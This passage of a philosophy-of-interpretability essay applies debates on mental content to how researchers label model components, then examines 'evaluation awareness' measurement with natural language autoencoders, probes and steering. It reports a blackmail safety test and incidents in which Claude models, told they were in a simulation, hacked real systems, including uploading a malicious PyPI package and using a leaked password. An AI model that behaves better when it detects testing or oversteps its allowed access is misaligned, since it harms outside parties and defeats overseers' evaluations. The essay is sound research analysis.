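Other rules give the same result for duplicates. A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on two models' activations at once. Each of its components has a direction in both models, and for two identical models these directions should match. Researchers can also compare directions without running any text, if both belong to the same activation space. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this in 2025 for autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting numbers. Only about 30% of the components had a counterpart. Which components researchers find in a single model therefore depends partly on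 those starting numbers, which have nothing to do with the environment.

Matching by label looks more likely to depend on the outside world, since labels name things in it. Suppose researchers label the components of two models automatically and pair those whose labels are most similar in meaning. The labelling model receives only activating examples. These are the same strings for the duplicates, so with the same settings it will produce the label "water" for both, and the components will be matched. The comparison would separate them only if somebody first found out where each model's text came from and labelled one component "H₂O" and the other "XYZ".

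Comparing a language model with an image classifier takes more knowledge of the world, because the two cannot receive the same input. A researcher has to pair photographs with captions, and she treats a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge as equivalent to a sentence about it because she knows that both are about the same bridge. But once she has chosen the pairs, the correlation depends only on pixels, tokens and weights. Researchers on Twin Earth would have the same pixels and tokens and would get the same correlation. Francescotti's distinction applies here too, because the researcher's knowledge helps her find the match but does not determine whether two components match.

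In practice, then, interpretability researchers sort components individualistically, whatever they call them. Their present rules may or may not be the best ones for every purpose. Burge thinks a science can have commitments its practitioners have never stated. According to the introduction to his interview with Muñoz-Suárez, he holds that perceptual psychologists assumed anti-individualism without stating it. Judging by their matching rules, interpretability researchers may have an unstated commitment to individualism.

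### What the work of the label can prove

We can find out what a label contributes by replacing it with an arbitrary name. In the Dallas case, the "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" groups become A, B and C. A strengthens B, B combines with C, and the network outputs "Austin". This account still explains why the token appeared, and every intervention on the groups has the same result as before.

The new version is harder to follow, though, and it gives no basis for predicting what B will do in a different prompt. A reader who knows that B is the "Texas" group can guess that activating it in a question about a state's largest city will favour "Houston". The label therefore summarises the expected results of many possible experiments, most of which nobody has run.

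It does not follow that the label supported the guess about Houston because of its broad content. To test that, we need to replace the label again, this time with a narrow description such as "the state, whichever it is, that these texts call 'Texas'", which supports the guess just as well. If an explanation still holds after this change, it never depended on which state the component represents, or on whether there was a real state.

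| Explanation | With an arbitrary name | With a narrow description |
|---|---|---|
| Why the network output "Austin" on this prompt | Survives | Survives |
| What the component will do in new prompts | Loses its basis | Survives |
| Why suppressing the component keeps a promise made to Maria Lopez | Loses its basis | Fails if the description also fits another woman |

In the last row, it matters which person the component is about. Egan could still say that the content does not help to produce the output. In her view, only the formal properties of two states explain why one leads to the other, while content explains how a process with those properties performs a task that we describe in terms of the world. She separates the two more sharply in her later *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, where she holds that the very same kind of state could have had a different content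 or none. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe her as holding that the vehicles are real parts of the brain, while talk of their content is a "gloss" that helps us with our projects.

*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues instead that content is part of the explanation in some areas of neuroscience, using Egan's own criteria for explanatory relevance. Replacing the label can show that an explanation gets worse without a certain content, but it cannot settle this disagreement. Egan's defenders will say the lost content was a useful gloss, and her critics will say it was part of the explanation. Either way, a content can be indispensable to an explanation that does not use it to sort anything.

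### The verdicts

The table applies these philosophers' positions to a study in which researchers intervene on a component, label it "Texas", and treat the label as a description of what the component represents. None of the philosophers was discussing language models when they argued about Marr.

| Position | Is the duplicate's component on Twin Earth of the same kind? | Verdict on the explanation |
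|---|---|---|
| Burge | No, because it represents Twin Texas | Anti-individualist |
| Segal | Yes, because both represent the same broader thing | Individualist |
| Egan | Yes, although one represents Texas and the other Twin Texas | Individualist, with broad content added |
| Shagrir | Yes in this case, because the content has the same structure in both worlds | Content can affect the sorting in other cases |
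| Morton | The mechanism is the same, but each world may justify its own interpretation | Anti-individualist in the choice of interpretation, individualist about how the mechanism works |
| Francescotti | The method and the label do not say | Undecided |

Burge, Segal and Egan disagree because three plausible claims cannot all be true:

- Internal duplicates have components of the same kinds.
- The labels ascribe broad content, which can differ between internal duplicates.
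- Components with different contents are of different kinds.

The first two claims allow the Earth and Twin Earth components to be the same kind while representing different states, but the third rules this out. Any two of the claims are consistent, so each philosopher needs to give up only one. Burge rejects the claim that duplicates have components of the same kinds, Segal rejects broad content, and Egan rejects the claim that content sorts components into kinds.

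Egan's choice fits current interpretability best. The interventions and matching rules commit researchers to treating duplicates alike, and many researchers also want labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" to be about the actual bridge. They can have both if they use the label to describe a component but not to decide which other components are of the same kind. Researchers who prefer Burge's view can also be consistent, but they have to change the matching rules, because a correlation of 1 would no longer be enough to show that two models share a component.

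Researchers who sort components by mechanism for one purpose and by history for another can make mistakes if they switch between the two without noticing. Suppose a second company makes the same promise to Maria Lopez about its own model, which learned from posts about the other dentist of that name. Its engineers take the component that the first company correctly labelled "Maria Lopez", find one in their model whose activations match it almost perfectly on a shared set of test sentences, and copy the label across. They suppress the component and report that they have kept the promise. The match was good evidence that the two components respond to the same strings, but the engineers treated it as evidence that the components are about the same woman.

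## A worked case: the label "thinks it is being tested"

Before releasing a language model, developers test how it behaves when it has a chance to deceive, cheat or do harm. A model that recognises these tests and behaves better during them will look safer than it is. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They want to find it in the model's activations, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

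Whether a conversation is a test depends on who started it and why, but the model receives only tokens. Suppose a customer asks for help with a spreadsheet, and the developer later uses exactly the same tokens as a test. With the same weights and settings, both conversations produce the same activations. They are internal duplicates in different surroundings, like Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth, except that this case could occur in practice.

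If a researcher labels a state found in both conversations "is being tested", the label is right in the test and wrong in the customer's conversation. The label "thinks it is being tested" could be right in both, since a thought can be false. The thought would then be true in the test and false in the customer's conversation, although no measurement of the model could distinguish the two cases. Oscar's thought and his twin's are about different liquids, whereas these two states could both represent the conversation as a test and differ only in whether that is true. But the state might not represent tests at all and might only respond to prompts that look artificial.

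### From activations to sentences and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for evaluation awareness in Anthropic's models using a new method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA describes the activations at one layer and token in a paragraph of English. The paragraph labels the model's state at that moment, whereas each label in the earlier examples described one component across many inputs.

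An NLA consists of two language models made from copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation vector. The researchers insert the vector, h, at one position in this prompt, in place of the numbers that would normally represent a token. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The other model, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the passages without seeing h and outputs an estimate of the vector, ĥ.

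Training rewards the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor get close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. Suppose guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 0.50, and the reconstructor's error is 0.15. The score is then 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The NLAs the team evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

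Text can get a high reconstruction score without being true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalised the verbalizer for moving far from that style. The team had instructed Opus to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text stops. The verbalizer therefore learned to write this kind of description before the reconstruction score influenced it.

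The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about specifics, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

### Moving the measure

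In one safety test, Anthropic checks whether Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

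Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check this against what the model really believed, so they tried to change how likely it was to believe it was being tested and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed too. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the NLA's description at each one. They counted a transcript as evaluation-aware if at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

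Counting any one of 50 makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If each description has a small chance q of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of wrongly counting the transcript is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

With q at one in a thousand, this is already about 5%. The team estimated the actual rate by running the measure on 50 real transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The measure flagged 2 of them (4%), both conversations about designing tests.

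They made three kinds of change:

- **Tests against real use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.
- **Steering.** The team took the difference between activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and on a matched prompt, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it.
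- **More realistic prompts.** A chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Across eleven evaluations, such rewriting lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is less informative than it looks, because the team added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. A description that mentions testing may therefore show only that the verbalizer can read the added vector. Subtracting the vector is a better test, because it lowered the measure in transcripts where the descriptions had mentioned testing without steering. This suggests that the original state has something in common with the effect of being told about a test.

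The measure can also miss evaluation awareness. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's own words did. The descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens next to a written remark about being tested.

### A look-alike state

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score rewards a description for identifying a state, whether or not it is right about what the state does. Their invented example describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may be able to recover the state's vector from the mention of those words alone, in which case deleting the part about bad news would leave the score unchanged. A false account of the state's purpose would score just as well if its wording led the reconstructor to the same vector.

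The original team found that removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but they tested only claims about the input text, and the difference was noisy. Removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this if the score rewarded closeness to the right vector rather than truth.

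They accept that the three manipulations reveal some state that tracks the difference between tests and real use, but deny that the manipulations show this state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), would respond in the same way, being more active on tests than in real use and less active when the prompts are made realistic.

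Research on smaller models shows that this is possible. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied the probes that researchers often use to detect evaluation awareness. She trained one in the usual way, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for benchmark questions and real user requests. She then rewrote real requests in benchmark format. For comparison, she trained another probe on data in which both tests and real requests came in both formats. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

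| Prompts | Usual training | Training with both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Casual lines from a test dataset | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe was detecting the format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the other probe as recovering a genuine signal of context, but this may overstate the result. The casual lines were the opening turns of conversations from a dataset that tests dialogue reasoning. An isolated opening turn may contain no sign that it belongs to a test, so a probe that classifies all of them as tests may have learned to recognise the dataset.

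The answer may also vary between models. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), models from three families judged whether a prompt was a test and explained why. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons from models with fewer than 5 billion weights. For models with 12 billion or more, they made up about 60%, while recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt made up about 35%. The reasons the models wrote may not be what drove their answers. If the trend continues in larger models, the format explanation is less likely for a model like Opus 4.6, but results from models this small can't show whether it does. A model could also recognise a benchmark question without believing it is being tested, since a student might have pasted the question into a chat.

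The direction that researchers call evaluation awareness depends on how they word their prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrapped the same tasks in six announcements of a test and six descriptions of real use. Pairing each announcement with each description gave 36 directions for each of ten open models. Directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular). The average cosine between directions from different pairs of wordings was 0.37. In one family of models, changing only the description of real use changed the conclusion from "larger models are more aware" to "larger models are less aware". Noël presents this as a problem with the measurement and draws no conclusion about whether models represent being tested.

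### What the NLA team claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated much of this objection. They write that the model's belief is unobservable, and that they have shown only that their measure moves in the same direction as the belief should. A measure of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested. They use the measure to compare conditions, and they recommend treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods. They did this in other case studies. For example, when NLA descriptions suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 took an English-speaking user for a Russian, the team went on to find faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

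These cautions answer the criticism of confusing a good reconstruction with a true description, but they don't fully support the label. The paper's abstract describes cases in which "Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated", and Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), states that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Both statements are stronger than a claim that a measure moves in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld add that the advice to check by other methods is hardest to follow for evaluation awareness and hidden goals, where there is no independent record of what the model believes.

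A technique from the original paper offers a partial check. The researchers edit a description, have the reconstructor turn the old and new versions into vectors, and steer with the difference. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the resulting difference made the model give more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. If editing a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the score gives no support for that clause. If the edit does change it, researchers can steer and see whether the model behaves as they would expect from the clause.

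For evaluation awareness, researchers could change "this is a safety test" to "this is a real company" and see whether the model becomes more willing to blackmail Kyle. A change in its willingness would show that the state affects the decision. It would not show whether the state is a belief, because the model may respond to the steering vector as it would to a new instruction in the prompt, as Šekrst and Geld point out about the reward case.

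### When the simulation is real

A belief can be mistaken only if it is about something that can turn out otherwise. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in its cybersecurity tests gives an example. In each test, a Claude model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access and was asked to break into a fictional company's system. A configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, and they broke into real systems.

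In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

Suppose the model had a state that represented its surroundings as simulated. That state was mistaken because of how someone had set up the computer network. If a perfect replica of the internet had returned the same data, the model would have had the same activations and the state would have been correct. But if the state only tracked whether prompts looked artificial, it was not mistaken, since the prompt did describe a fictional company. Whether the state was mistaken therefore depends on what it represented as well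 as on the network.

The case also shows that the phrase "evaluation awareness" covers two different claims, that Mythos 5 was being tested and that its actions could affect nobody outside the test. The first claim was true, but the second was false. A researcher who found "this is a test" in an NLA description could not tell from those words whether the model had made the dangerous mistake of believing the second claim.

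Did Mythos 5 really believe that the internet was simulated? In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account of three of the incidents, in which the company stated that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they took them for part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about beliefs based only on what the model had written. It had since collected three kinds of evidence:

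- When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received, one at a time and without context, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for only 1% of its actions.
- The researchers replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, with stronger evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test in about 45% of them, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.
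- For 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, NLA descriptions contained a signal that it was real.

The replays are the best evidence about the role of the belief. If the model had been acting because it thought the internet was simulated, making it doubt this should have made it more cautious. Its writing changed a great deal, but its actions hardly changed. By contrast, an unnamed research model in another incident backed down every time the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the environment was real, compared with 5.5% of the time without the insertion.

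The NLA result is weaker. Anthropic treats it as inconclusive, and Šekrst and Geld's objection also applies to it. A description containing "the network is real" may identify a state that responds to genuine-looking web pages, whether or not the model has drawn any conclusion from them.

The model's history doesn't settle whether the state represents simulations or anything that looks like one, either. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulations. On a historical account of content, this is some reason to say that the state represents simulations. But if artificial-looking environments in training were nearly always simulated, training did little to teach the model to distinguish the two.

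### Three wordings of the finding

The results for Opus 4.6 can support three different claims. To see how they differ, suppose a hospital uses the model to sort real patient referrals. The hospital's forms are rigid, give four lettered options and replace patients' names with obvious placeholders, so they look a lot like a benchmark.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | Prediction for the hospital |
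|---|---|---|
| Internal role: "Prompts of this kind produce state S, and S changes the model's answers in this way." | Records of which prompts produce S, and interventions on S that change behaviour | If the forms produce S, the answers will change as they did under intervention |
| Pointer: "The state we call 'evaluation awareness' is more common in these tests than in Claude Code transcripts." | A procedure that finds the same state again with other graders and wordings | The procedure will flag referrals whose activations resemble those it flagged before |
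| Broad content: "The model represents this conversation as a test." | Evidence that S follows signs of testing when format does not, that the model uses it, and that its history connects it with tests | Good evidence that the patients are real will switch S off, even if the forms stay the same |

The internal-role wording does not depend on a claim about what S represents. It gives the same prediction for real referrals and for an identical batch that the developer sends as a test. To support it, researchers would have to show how S affects the model's behavior. The three manipulations measured changes in the NLA's descriptions, so they did not show this.

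The pointer wording fits the published evidence best. In this wording, "evaluation awareness" picks out the state the researchers mean, as Le Verrier's description picked out Neptune. But the wording gives no basis for predicting how the model will treat the referrals. Noël's results are also a reason for caution, because two teams may use the same name for states that have little in common.

The broad wording leads to the riskiest prediction. Researchers could test it with prompts in which format and evidence conflict, such as a casual message containing a leaked note that it is part of a safety test, or a hospital form with convincing proof that the patient exists. If S followed the format, they should withdraw the label. If it followed the evidence, they could rule out the look-alike state, but they would still need the model's history to determine what S represents. If puzzle fans on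 another planet had written all the same test-like text for fun, a duplicate model there would pass the same experiments, but its S might represent a game instead of a test.

If the broad wording is right and S is active on a real referral, the model is mistaken, and the hospital could correct it with better evidence. If S responds only to format, the model has made no mistake, and the hospital would do better to redesign its forms. A developer who wants to know whether a safety test made the model look safer than it is has to find out whether S changes the model's behaviour and whether S is also active in real use. She can do both with the internal-role wording alone.
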